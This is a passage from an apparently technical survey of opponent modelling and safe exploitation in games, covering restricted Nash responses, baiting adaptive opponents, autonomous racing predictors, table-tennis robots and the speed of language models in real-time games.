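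The library of styles has the same problem, but worse. The earlier example of Bayes' rule assumes that the opponent keeps one style for the whole match, so 150 rushing moves build up enormous odds in favour of the rusher. If the opponent then switched to blocking, it would take about 170 exchanges to bring the odds back to even. Capping the rusher's probability at 99% cuts that to about 14 exchanges.

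### Blending old and recent evidence

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a game-playing language model an equilibrium policy as its starting point and a running estimate of which of several styles the opponent is playing. The estimate gives 85% weight to a belief based on every game so far and 15% to one based on the last ten games. They chose ten games after a trial in which a one-game window left the estimate almost flat. They chose the 85% weight after a small pilot, as a compromise that favours stability.

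The 85% weight makes the blend slow to adapt. If a program used the same blend on its move counts in the example above, with a 40-move window as the recent part, it would need 105 moves to change its reply, compared with 33 if the weights were equal.

Chen and colleagues tested the blend on opponents who changed style after game 20 of 40. The games were Leduc poker, Liar's Dice (a bluffing game with hidden dice) and Goofspiel, in which both players secretly bid cards for a series of prizes. Each cell gives the total payoff before and after the switch.

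| Game | SAGE | SAGE without the recent belief | Equilibrium policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | +4, +19 | −24, +17 | −5, +15 |
| Liar's Dice | +10, +24 | +16, +10 | +18, +24 |
| Goofspiel | +62, +236 | +11, +46 | +15, +92 |

The recent belief seems to help, but the table is poor evidence that it does so by detecting the switch. In Leduc, the two versions scored almost the same after the switch, and nearly all of SAGE's advantage came from the first 20 games, before it happened. In Goofspiel, SAGE was far ahead both before and after. Only Liar's Dice shows the expected pattern, and there the equilibrium policy, which doesn't adapt to its opponent, did best overall.

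### What a best response puts at risk

Always guarding earns an average of +2 an exchange if the 60/30/10 prediction is up to date, but loses 10 an exchange if the opponent now always throws. For guarding to gain on average, the program needs to be more than 83% sure that the opponent will play as predicted rather than throw.

One precaution is to guard 30% of the time and play the 40/40/20 equilibrium otherwise. The equilibrium averages zero against any opponent, so this mix earns 0.6 on average if the prediction holds and loses 3 if the opponent always throws. Because it reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion, the program still has to be 83% sure of its prediction to break even.

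A better precaution is to give up only the throws. Attacking 40% of the time and guarding 60% earns +1 against the predicted opponent. An opponent who always throws or always guards beats this mix by 2 points, and one who always attacks loses to it.

| Policy (attack / guard / throw) | Against 60/30/10 | Against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | +2 | −10 |
| 28 / 58 / 14 (30% guard, 70% equilibrium) | +0.6 | −3 |
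| 40 / 60 / 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 0 | 0 |

The 40/60/0 policy gains half as much as the best response and is a fifth as exploitable. No other policy that risks 2 points earns more against this opponent.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave a general way to find such policies, which they call restricted Nash responses. The program computes an equilibrium of a modified game and plays its side of it. In that game, the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything, including the best counter to the program's policy. The result is ordinary equilibrium play when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any *p* above 0, no other policy earns more against the model without being more exploitable.

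In the small game, the program should ignore the prediction and play 40/40/20 if *p* is below two thirds, play 40/60/0 if *p* is between two thirds and eight ninths, and always guard if *p* is higher. At *p* = 75%, half of the opponent's free moves are guards and half are throws, so the opponent's overall mixture is 45/35/20. Attacking and guarding then both earn +0.25 and throwing loses 1, so the program gains nothing by changing from 40/60/0.

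Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled each of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million recorded hands, and built two counter-strategies for each, a best response and a restricted Nash response with exploitability held near 100 units. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand. These are the results for four of the targets, with the average against the other six programs and an equilibrium player alongside:

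| Target | Best response: target, others | Restricted response: target, others | Equilibrium: target, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +137, −167 | +85, +37 | +36, +59 |
| A60 | +2,170, −472 | +582, +7 | +93, +51 |
| A80 | +1,048, −318 | +293, +11 | +41, +58 |
| S1399 | +118, −30 | +112, +50 | +68, +54 |

The best responses could do badly against programs they weren't built for. Six of the seven, all but the one built for A60, lost to A60, a weak program that the equilibrium player beats by 93. The restricted responses did only slightly worse than an equilibrium player against programs other than their target. They also coped with small changes in the opponent. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long their designers ran the same algorithm. The best response to S1399 won 30% less from S1239 than S1239's own best response did, while the restricted response to S1399 won only 6 units less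 than the 111 won by S1239's own restricted response.

Plain mixing looks even worse in larger games. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) compared a restricted response in Leduc poker with a fixed mixture of best response and equilibrium, using the same opponent model and the same *p*. The mixture's exploitability was 2.04 chips a hand, 13.6 times its allowance, while the restricted response's exploitability was 0.15. Against one opponent who strayed slightly from equilibrium in many situations, a restricted response at *p* = 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

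A player can gain more from a correct belief about the opponent than it risks losing from a wrong one only if the game has enough moves to choose between. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so every policy is a mixture of the same two moves. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that a player in this game can gain more from a correct belief only by accepting at least as much extra loss from a wrong one.

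### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The program could also limit how much it risks losing. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed playing the best reply that keeps the possible loss within a set limit, and varying that limit in a controlled way over the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how to deviate from equilibrium while keeping the expected result at or above the game's value, even against a perfect opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes their program as keeping a running balance of the opponent's "gifts" and risking no more than that balance.

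The three-move game has no gifts. Rushers, blockers and over-guarders all break even against 40/40/20, so the account never leaves zero and the program has to stay at equilibrium for the whole match. Adding the fourth move, standing idle, changes that, because the equilibrium policy earns an average of 6 points whenever the opponent idles:

1. The account starts at zero, so the program plays 40/40/20.
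2. The opponent idles once. The balance rises to 6, and the program may now use any policy with an exploitability of 6 or less. Always guarding is still too risky, but 40/60/0 is allowed.
3. The opponent throws against 40/60/0, which loses 2 on average. The balance falls to 4.
4. The opponent attacks, which 40/60/0 beats by 3 on average. The balance rises to 7.

If the opponent keeps punishing the program, the balance runs down and the program returns to equilibrium, having lost only what it gained from the opponent's idling. The account records average scores rather than the results of single exchanges, so a program that happened to guard while the opponent idled is credited with 6 even though it won nothing. A lucky throw against a guard earns no credit under 40/40/20.

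For a fighting game this is attractive on paper, since weak opponents waste a great many moves. The difficulty is in keeping the account.

### Why the guarantees stay with small games

Both methods need an equilibrium, or something close to one, and a way to compute how much any policy could lose. Leduc poker has only 936 distinguishable situations, so Li and Huang's program can check each new policy against its worst possible opponent before playing it. A wrong model then reduces the gain but never breaks the limit, and all 36,000 hands they audited in three small games stayed within it.

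Texas hold'em was already too large to solve in full, so Johanson and colleagues grouped similar hands until about 6.5 billion states were left. Each restricted response then took somewhat less than a day to compute. In FightingICE, even if each player chooses only among the 40 actions a program can usefully select, and only once every half second, two seconds of fighting allow about 6.6 trillion sequences of paired moves. That is about a thousand times the number of states in the reduced poker game. Many of these sequences lead to similar situations, but nobody has a way of grouping them that preserves the right answer, and a program that updates its model would have to solve the game again in a five-second break.

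Looking only a few moves ahead makes the search feasible, but it loses the guarantee and some of the gain from exploiting the opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that a search that stops at a fixed depth and assumes good play from then on can't exploit the opponent's later mistakes. In its example, a ship-placing game, the opponent's shots leave one corner safe, but a search that covers only the placing of the ships never discovers this.

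*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) offers a more modest standard for large games. A program's strategy in these games is already exploitable without an opponent model, so the paper requires only that adapting to the opponent not make it more exploitable. A fighting-game program could aim for a similar standard, but it would have to estimate its exploitability by training opponents to beat it, and they could miss a weakness.

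A program could also apply the restricted response to a small table at each decision. Testing Yamamoto's 24 replies against the five moves on one of Kim and Kim's lists would take 120 simulations. The program could then solve the table with *p* set to, for example, 75%, and pick its move at random using the probabilities in the solution. The solution would be safe only within that table, which leaves out the opponent's other moves and everything after the simulation ends, but the program would at least no longer play the reply it rates highest every time.

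The amount of data is also a limit. Li and Huang's program treats a habit as real only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium. A program with a rule like that would never react to the over-guarder from the small game, who guards exactly 10 points too often. The blocker guards 20 points too often, but even an ordinary 95% interval would need more than 90 moves, about three quarters of a round, to clear the margin. In their larger poker game, Li and Huang found that short matches confirmed too few habits for the program to exploit.

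### Bait

An opponent can trap a program that always plays the best response to its model, with only a small loss of hit points. Suppose that in round one the opponent makes 51 attacks, 47 guards and 22 throws. That is almost the equilibrium mixture, but guarding against it gains about 0.3 hit points an exchange. Even if the program guards throughout round one, the opponent falls only 35 hit points behind. A program that trains in the break and then freezes its model will guard in every exchange of round two. The opponent throws each time, and 40 throws use up all of the program's 400 hit points.

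The restricted response is hard to bait this way because it needs more confidence to leave the equilibrium when the habit is slighter. Against the 60/30/10 opponent it left once *p* passed two thirds, but against this one *p* has to pass 94%.

Updating after every move also makes the trap fail. A program that keeps all its records would stop guarding after three throws, by which time the opponent would have gained 30 points after giving up 35. If the opponent used a round of 60/30/10 as bait, the trap would last about 15 throws and gain 150 points, but the opponent could have lost 240 points in the round of rushing beforehand.

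But a program that updates after every move is predictable in another way. If the opponent knows the rule and sees the same moves, it can compute the program's next reply and counter it. The opponent throws when the records lead the program to guard, guards when they lead it to attack, and attacks when they lead it to throw. The opponent's own frequencies then settle at 40/40/20, so a tally would suggest an equilibrium player that can't be exploited, even though the program loses every exchange, by an average of 8 points.

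A predictor with a shorter memory is easier to exploit. One that remembers a single move always plays the best response to the opponent's last action. Blum and Dutz's proof, which also appears in *Strategies to Exploit Myopic and Gamblers Fallacy Opponents*, shows that an opponent who can't see the payoffs can beat this player by trying each of the game's *n* actions and noting the reply. The opponent then wins every round from round *n* + 2 onwards, or from the fifth round in rock-paper-scissors. The window that copes best with a changing opponent is therefore easy to exploit for an opponent who knows about it, unless the program randomises.

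Caen and colleagues' StratFormer may be open to bait too, because it is trained towards the pure best response against any opponent who could lose 0.40 big blinds or more per hand. That is sensible against opponents who really are reckless, but they tested it only against fixed opponents. A player who raised recklessly for a hundred hands and then stopped would face StratFormer when it is easiest to exploit.

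### Reasoning about what the other expects

Human players routinely bait each other. In *Spies of the Mind*, the fighting game designer David Sirlin gives an example from *Virtua Fighter 3*. A player who blocks an attack gets a throw that is guaranteed unless the opponent expects it and escapes. Against players who always throw, escaping becomes automatic. The thrower then switches to a slow, powerful move, which can't be thrown during its wind-up and which hits anyone trying to escape a throw. The defender learns to block this move, but a throw beats a block. Sirlin argues that the slow move is worth using occasionally, even though the throw is better, because fear of it makes throws land again.

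Sirlin calls each step of this reasoning a layer and argues that a game needs only enough counters to reach the third, since the fourth returns to the original move. The small game also returns to its starting move after three steps. A player wins the exchange by thinking one step further than the opponent, but can lose it by thinking two steps further. Sirlin notes that a beginner who always throws will sometimes catch an expert, who blocks because he expects something cleverer, but will never catch an intermediate player, who escapes throws out of habit.

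A predictor therefore also has to estimate how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking, as MBOM does with a separate model for each depth of reasoning. The opponent can exploit this by pretending to reason at one depth and then switching.

Players also use moves that look bad. In *Presence of Mind*, Sirlin writes about Alex Valle, a top player who often chooses options that are worse in theory because they confuse opponents and break their concentration. These moves can't break a program's concentration, but they can lead to situations for which it has few recorded examples. A nearest-neighbour vote or a small network will then extrapolate from whatever examples it has.

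### When the opponent learns from every use

A careful program might wait for enough evidence before exploiting a habit. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) keeps a set of opponent strategies that contains the real one with high probability, and departs from the safe policy only when the observations justify it. In the small game, about 20 moves from a 60/30/10 opponent are enough to be 95% confident that guarding is worthwhile on average. That confidence applies only to the moves the opponent has already made, so an opponent who fakes a habit as bait would also pass the test.

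In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) studied a player who tries strategies in practice games, decides when to stop, and picks one for the next game, while the opponent learns from every practice game. They showed that no amount of evidence is enough to justify committing to a strategy at once. In their example, players take one or two stones at a time from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last one wins. After the opponent's opening move, both of the player's replies lose to correct play, so the player wins only when the opponent errs. Each time the opponent reaches a position, it becomes less likely to err there, so a strategy's record of past wins overstates its chance of winning the next game.

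The proof compares two opponents. One leaves a weakness open permanently, and the other closes it after exactly *n* games. After *n* games the player has seen the same results from both, so any rule that commits to exploiting the weakness at that point against the first opponent also does so against the second. A rule that depends only on the visible record does even worse, because the opponent can see the record too and close the weakness just before the player relies on it.

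The player therefore needs a secret, which in Lyu and Xu's method for a single strategy is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn before practice begins. After each game, the method updates a measure of how strongly the results favour a win rate above the target. Whenever that measure reaches a new high, the method adds the excess over a cap to a running total, which can grow by no more than the permitted error rate per game. The player commits to the strategy when the total passes the secret number. An opponent who can't see the number doesn't know which game to prepare for, and the chance of committing to a strategy that has already stopped working stays below the permitted error rate.

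This protection takes a lot of practice. Suppose the target is a 60% win rate, the strategy starts at 80%, and the player accepts a 10% chance of error. Lyu and Xu's formula gives 60 games, up to a constant factor. If the opponent could never change, the formula would use a logarithm in place of the error rate and give about 14. For the advantage to last through 60 games of practice, the win rate may fall by no more than about a third of a percentage point per game. If the opponent fixes mistakes faster than that, no method can exploit them with this assurance. With several strategies, the player first screens them in blocks of doubling length and runs the full test on the first to pass, which adds practice games for every candidate.

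Libratus, the poker program that beat four professionals in 2017, changed its strategy during the 120,000-hand match. Lyu and Xu report that between sessions it computed new responses to the bet sizes the professionals had used most. The more they relied on a profitable bet size, the more likely it was to stop working.

Lyu and Xu's practice games carry no score, but every exchange in a fighting match affects hit points, so a program can't use 60 throws to find out whether throwing works. Lyu and Xu also assume that once the opponent has closed a weakness, it stays closed while the player keeps using the same strategy, but a tired or careless human may well reopen one. Their use of a secret does carry over to fighting games. A program that has found a profitable throw can vary at random when it uses the throw and how long it keeps using it, so that an opponent who has worked out its learning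 rule still can't tell which exchange to counter.

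## Race cars, table-tennis robots and language-model players

FightingICE gives a program an exact forward model, a fixed list of moves and an opponent whose habits a small network can learn. Other real-time contests lack some of these. A race car can steer at any angle within its range, and no simulator reproduces the behaviour of its tyres exactly. A language model needs no training on a new opponent, but it can take seconds to answer.

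### A rival car's next second

A rival almost never repeats a steering angle exactly, so a racing program can't count how often the rival chose each one. It needs regression, which estimates a number from earlier measurements. Several racing programs use a Gaussian process, a regression method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It resembles the nearest-neighbour vote, except that it averages numbers and gives closer records more weight.

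Suppose a program expects a rival to drive on the racing line, give or take 30 cm, and its measurements are off by about 10 cm. It then measures the rival 40 cm to the left of the line at one point on the track. At that point, the estimate moves 900/(900 + 100) = 90% of the way to the measurement, where 900 and 100 are the squares of the two uncertainties. Further along the track the measurement counts for less. If its influence fades over about a metre, the estimates are:

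| Distance from the measured point | Estimated position | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 36 cm left | 9.5 cm |
| 1 m | 22 cm left | 25 cm |
| 3 m | On the line | 30 cm |

With many records, the estimate and its variance are

*μ* = **k**ᵀ(*K* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹**y** and *v* = *k*₀ − **k**ᵀ(*K* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** lists the recorded deviations from the starting guess, *K* holds the similarity between every pair of records, **k** holds the similarity between the new situation and each record, *σ*² is the measurement variance and *k*₀ is the variance before any data. The matrix *I* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Doubling the number of records makes the inverse take eight times as long to compute, which matters for a program that has to run in real time during a race.

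Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022), in *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, used this method against a rival that blocks overtaking attempts. Their cars are a tenth of normal size. The program works as follows:

1. Before the race, it collects 5,000 records from simulated races. Each one holds the gap between the cars, their headings and speeds, the rival's place on the track and the bends ahead, together with how the rival's state changed over the next tenth of a second.
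2. It fits a Gaussian process to these records, using 200 representative points to save time.
3. During the race, it draws ten possible futures for the rival, each one second long. At every step it draws a change from the Gaussian process and adds it to the rival's state. The car's own planned path is one of the inputs, so the predicted rival moves to block it.
4. A controller searches for the steering and acceleration that make the most progress in that second without leaving the track or entering an ellipse around the rival's predicted positions. The more the ten futures differ, the larger the ellipse.
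5. The car carries out the first action, and the program predicts and plans again.

The controller can cut into the extra margin around the rival, but this lowers the plan's score, so it takes the risk only when the gain in progress is large enough. This kind of planning, called model predictive control, works like RHEA but searches over continuous controls with an approximate formula for the car's physics. The Gaussian process models both the rival's driving decisions and its car's physics, so the program needs no simulator for the rival.

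Zhu and colleagues compared the Gaussian process in simulation with two simpler predictors, using 100 starting positions for each setting. One predictor assumed constant speed and turning rate, and the other assumed the rival would race for progress without blocking. The Gaussian process had a clear lead in wins only when the rival blocked at the strength used in training. At every strength, though, it kept crashes below 10%, about as low as when the controller received the rival's true plan. Giving the controller that plan is close to a test with the opponent's true policy, which the fighting-game studies lack.

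They then ran ten races on real cars with each of two predictors:

| Result for the chasing car | Gaussian process | Rival assumed not to block |
|---|---|---|
| Overtook safely | 4 | 3 |
| Stayed behind without contact | 5 | 0 |
| Minor collision | 1 | 2 |
| Major collision | 0 | 5 |

The number of overtakes hardly differs, but a difference of one collision versus seven would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Prediction mainly helped the car decide when not to attempt an overtake. However, the rival ran the same type of blocking program in training and testing, so these races don't show how well the predictor would work against a different driver. The predictor did not learn during the race, and Zhu and colleagues left that for future work.

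### Learning the rival during the race

In *Predictive Spliner* (Baumann, Ghignone and colleagues, 2024), the car follows its rival for one lap and records the rival's speed and sideways position every 10 cm. One Gaussian process then estimates the rival's position at each point of the lap, and another estimates its speed.

The program uses the speeds to predict both cars' positions over time, as if they could pass through each other, and finds where they would start and stop overlapping. It plans an overtaking path for that stretch only, keeping a minimum distance from the rival's expected position and rejoining the racing line at the end. A planner that uses only the rival's current position tends to pull out too early and lose speed off the racing line. If the rival strays outside the expected range, the program can abandon the attempt. It can also refit both models after every lap.

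Baumann and colleagues compared this program with Spliner, the simpler planner they built it on. The speeds below are those of the fastest rival each could overtake, as a percentage of the overtaking car's speed. Each run continued until the car had overtaken five times.

| Rival's driving | Speed passed: Spliner | Speed passed: with prediction | Crashes: Spliner | Crashes: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
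| Racing line | 81.2% | 83.1% | 4 | 2 |
| Shortest path | 64.5% | 69.7% | 4 | 0 |
| Middle of the track | 71.9% | 80.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Steers by its own sensor | 62.2% | 70.4% | 4 | 1 |

The best-known result, passing a rival that drove at 83.1% of the car's own speed, is the smallest improvement, at 1.9 percentage points. The gains were larger against rivals that drove elsewhere on the track. Across all four rivals, the car crashed four times with prediction and 15 times without it.

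The new program also optimises its path, which Spliner doesn't, so prediction may not account for the whole gain. A second comparison better isolates the effect of prediction. Baumann and colleagues took a model predictive controller that avoided the rival's current position and gave it the predicted positions instead. Against the three rivals that followed a fixed path, its crashes fell from 16 to 4 over 15 overtakes, and it could pass faster rivals in every case.

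The car laps the track in 6.9 seconds at its own speed, so learning by following a rival for one lap at 83% of that speed takes only about eight seconds. Planning takes 8.4 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 26.6 ms, so some decisions must take far longer. A program with these planning times would miss some of FightingICE's 16.67 ms deadlines.

The model's weakness is that it predicts the rival's movement only from the rival's position on the track. The three rivals on fixed paths ignored the overtaking car, but a rival like Zhu's, which moves across to block, would leave its usual path just when the prediction matters most. The program would then probably abort the overtake and stay behind.

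Valenti and Notarstefano (2026), in *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems*, went further and updated the model at every 50 ms step. Their program assumes an approximate model of the other robot's physics but no knowledge of its policy. From two successive observations, it infers the other robot's speed and turning rate and adds them to a Gaussian process that estimates the policy. It then runs the estimated policy through the physics model to predict the other robot's path, much as a fighting-game planner combines an opponent model with a forward model.

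The program compresses all its observations into a fixed number of artificial records, which keeps the time per update constant. After each new observation, it combines that observation with the records and compresses them again. It starts from a model trained beforehand, so its first predictions aren't arbitrary. Valenti and Notarstefano tested it on overtaking and crossing manoeuvres instead of races, both in simulation and on real robots in an indoor arena.

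More frequent updates don't solve the problem of a rival that reacts, because the estimated policy depends only on the rival's own position and heading. It can't represent a rival that blocks in response to the car behind. The update also doesn't discount old evidence, so if the rival changed its habits on the same stretch of track, the old records would slow the estimate's adjustment.

### A robot that learns which of its strokes work

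Table-tennis players take turns hitting the ball, so a robot can see each shot before returning it. It has less need to predict its opponent than a fighting-game player does, but it has very little time to choose a stroke.

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, built a robot arm at Google DeepMind that plays full matches against people. It has 17 small neural networks, each trained in simulation to play one kind of stroke, and 13 of them are for rallies. Each time the opponent hits the ball in a rally, a higher-level program picks one of the 13 within 20 ms:

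1. It chooses forehand or backhand.
2. It looks up how well each stroke has returned similar balls. The tables come from 28,000 simulated balls, with corrections from real play.
3. Five hand-written rules each suggest a stroke. One aims at the player's weaker side, using a running record of how often the player has returned balls on the forehand, on the backhand and in the centre.
4. It adds each suggested stroke's expected return rate to a learned preference, turns the sums into probabilities with softmax, and draws a stroke at random. The randomness makes the robot harder to predict.

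After each shot, the program updates the preferences with a method called a gradient bandit. In its textbook form, the changes are

- for the stroke played: *α*(*R* − *R̄*)(1 − *π*)
- for every other stroke: −*α*(*R* − *R̄*)*π*

*R* is 1 if the robot's ball landed on the opponent's side and 0 if it didn't, *R̄* is the average of *R* so far, *π* is the stroke's probability before the update, and *α* is the step size. Suppose three strokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the robot has landed 60% of its shots, and *α* is 0.5. If the robot plays the first stroke and misses, the preferences change by −0.15, +0.09 and +0.06, and the probabilities become 44%, 34% and 22%.

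This is a policy gradient with the average subtracted, the step that RHEAOM-PG leaves out. The robot also chose the recorded strokes itself, which avoids the bias of learning a policy from someone else's moves.

The preferences measure which of the robot's strokes land against the balls this person hits, but they don't forecast the person's next shot. A return counts as a success even if the player smashes it back. The running record of the player's returns comes closer to an opponent model, but it only guides where the robot aims.

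A professional coach rated 59 volunteers, and 29 of them, none of whom had faced the robot before, played three games each against it. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches.

| Player's level | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0% | 34% |

The rules helped the table-tennis robot, which can't serve. The human served every point, and neither side could score on the serve. In a smaller trial where the human's serves counted, the robot won one of five matches.

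It is hard to tell how much the robot's learning contributed, because everyone played the version that learns. The robot always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players. The intermediate players did better in the second game, and the robot recovered somewhat in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues credit the recovery to learning.

The preferences also rest on little data. The robot's records list about 1,190 rally strokes, or around 40 a match, spread over 13 kinds of stroke. Most forehand preferences changed by 50% or more over a match, while the backhand ones barely changed. The three that changed most were for the strokes the robot used least, which it played 4, 25 and 27 times in the whole study. The robot may have dropped these strokes quickly because they failed, or a few lucky and unlucky shots may have shifted the preferences.

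The human players adapted too. Some noticed that the robot struggled with underspin, and those who mentioned it in their comments on the second and third games were significantly more likely to win. The robot returned about half of the balls that had some underspin and none that had a lot. Changing which strokes it preferred couldn't help much against heavy underspin, because none of them handled it well.

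Work from 2026 has moved more of the strategy into training. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to hit the ball to a chosen spot, froze that skill, and then trained a separate policy by self-play to choose among nine landing areas. Its inputs are the ball's recent positions, where both players stand, and the robot's previous target. In simulation, it won 89% of points against a copy that always aimed for the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that aimed away from the opponent. All of them used the same strokes, so the difference came from the choice of target.

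The humanoid has also played complete games to 11 points against a recreational player. It responds to the opponent's position, but it learned these responses before the match and has no method for learning a particular person's habits during play. Dong and colleagues also cite Ace, a robot that has played matches against elite and professional players, so robot table tennis has moved well beyond the amateur level of 2024. They mention older programs that modelled the opponent, including one that acted in anticipation of uncertain human behaviour. Anticipation could still help with fast balls. D'Ambrosio's robot has a delay of about 100 ms and returns to the same starting pose after every shot, so anticipating the next ball would let it start moving earlier.

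### Language models against a running clock

A language model can predict a new opponent's next action from a written record of the match, without training on that opponent. GPT-5.4 could do this to some extent in the October 2026 matching game, and SAGE adds a separate estimate of the opponent's style. However, those games paused for each answer.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept *Street Fighter* running while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes computed their answers. Each model received a description of the situation, the recent actions and a list of the character's moves. They made the models faster by storing some layers with 4-bit numbers and the rest with 8-bit ones, which loses some accuracy. The table shows how the compressed 3-billion-parameter model did in 40 matches against its 16-bit original, which took 349 ms to answer.

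| Layers at 4 bits | Delay | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

The first three results are too close to rank with 40 matches each, but all three beat the slower original. Beyond those three, the model's decline in quality outweighed the benefit of its extra speed. The game also accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 ms brings no advantage.

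Model size showed the same trade-off. In the ratings over all matches, the 3-billion-parameter version with 30% of its layers at 4 bits scored 5.99, while the best 7-billion version took 354 ms and scored 2.33. A 1.5-billion version answered in 142 ms but scored −1.25. These ratings are useful only for ranking the models. The 3-billion version won up to 80% of matches against its original version, which was rated 0.25, but a gap of six points on the usual Elo scale would mean winning only 51%.

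Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested larger and newer models in a shooting game they built. The game has four players, so it is a looser comparison than a duel. In the competitive version, every player fights all the others, and a score from 0 to 1 rewards survival time and defeated opponents. The researchers ran each match in three ways: with the game waiting for every answer, advancing every 250 ms, or advancing every 40 ms. They switched off the models' extended reasoning. The second tournament used only models that they ran on their own hardware, plus two simple programs for comparison.

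| Tournament | Player | Median delay | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3,235 ms | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 1 | GPT-5.4 | 1,459 ms | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,861 ms | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | Qwen-3.5 9B | 97 ms | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | Gemma-4 E4B | 65 ms | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Qwen-3.5 27B | 208 ms | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
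| 2 | Gemma-4 31B | 301 ms | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Rule-based bot | 0 ms | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Random moves | 0 ms | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Gemini-3.1 Pro was the slowest model but had the highest score in its tournament at every speed. Its score fell by a third when the game ran fastest, and its shooting accuracy across all the game's modes fell from 82% to 23%. In the second tournament, the rule-based bot was well behind the two larger models when the game waited for them, but ahead of them at 40 ms. The weakest players gained slightly because their opponents played worse, not because they played better themselves.

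Part of the loss comes from how the game handles a missing answer. Each answer controls the character for one step, and the character then stands still until the next answer arrives. At 40 ms a step, Gemini-3.1 Pro acted in about one step out of 81. A simple program that kept the character moving between answers might recover some of the lost score, so these figures may overstate the unavoidable loss from slow answers.

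The results give little evidence about predicting opponents, because neither study scored the models' forecasts and the main ROAR tests gave the models no memory of earlier moves. Wang and colleagues did add memory and step-by-step reasoning in a cooperative version of the game, and both models they tried improved when the game paused for them. But the additions raised Gemini-3.1 Pro's delay from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds, and at 40 ms it did worse than without them. Qwen-3.5 9B still took only 186 ms and kept some of its gain when the game ran in real time. Asking a model to write out a prediction before every move would also add delay.

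In a fighting game with a five-second break between rounds, a model that takes three seconds to answer could instead use the break to read the records of the last round and describe the opponent's habits, leaving the frame-by-frame choices to a fast planner. Neither study tried this. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the delays and scores in the ROAR table may already be out of date.

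### What each program learns, and when

| Program | What it estimates | When it learns about this opponent | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, racing | The rival's path over the next second | Before the race | 75 ms |
| Baumann and colleagues, racing | The rival's path and speed around the lap | During one lap (about 8 s), then after each lap | 8.4 ms on average |
| Valenti and Notarstefano, robot driving | The other robot's speed and turning at each position | Every 50 ms | Under 50 ms |
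| D'Ambrosio and colleagues, table tennis | Which of its own strokes land | After every shot | Under 20 ms |
| Dong and colleagues, table tennis | The best place to aim | Not at all; it trains by self-play beforehand | Once per stroke |
| Kang and colleagues, *Street Fighter* | Its own next action | From the recent actions in each request | 142–394 ms |

The amount of information in each observation explains much of the difference in learning speed. A car following a rival records the rival's position and speed every 10 cm of track, and these measurements stay consistent if the rival repeats its path each lap. After eight seconds, the program has enough data to plan an overtaking move. The table-tennis robot gets only one yes-or-no result per shot, and in a whole match it tries each rally stroke about three times on average.

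A fighting game falls between racing and table tennis. A round contains perhaps 120 moves, far more than the number of shots in a table-tennis match, but the opponent has good reason not to repeat them. A racing driver who knows about the prediction still loses time by leaving the fastest path, whereas a player in the attack-guard-throw game can switch to the unpredictable 40/40/20 mixture without losing anything.
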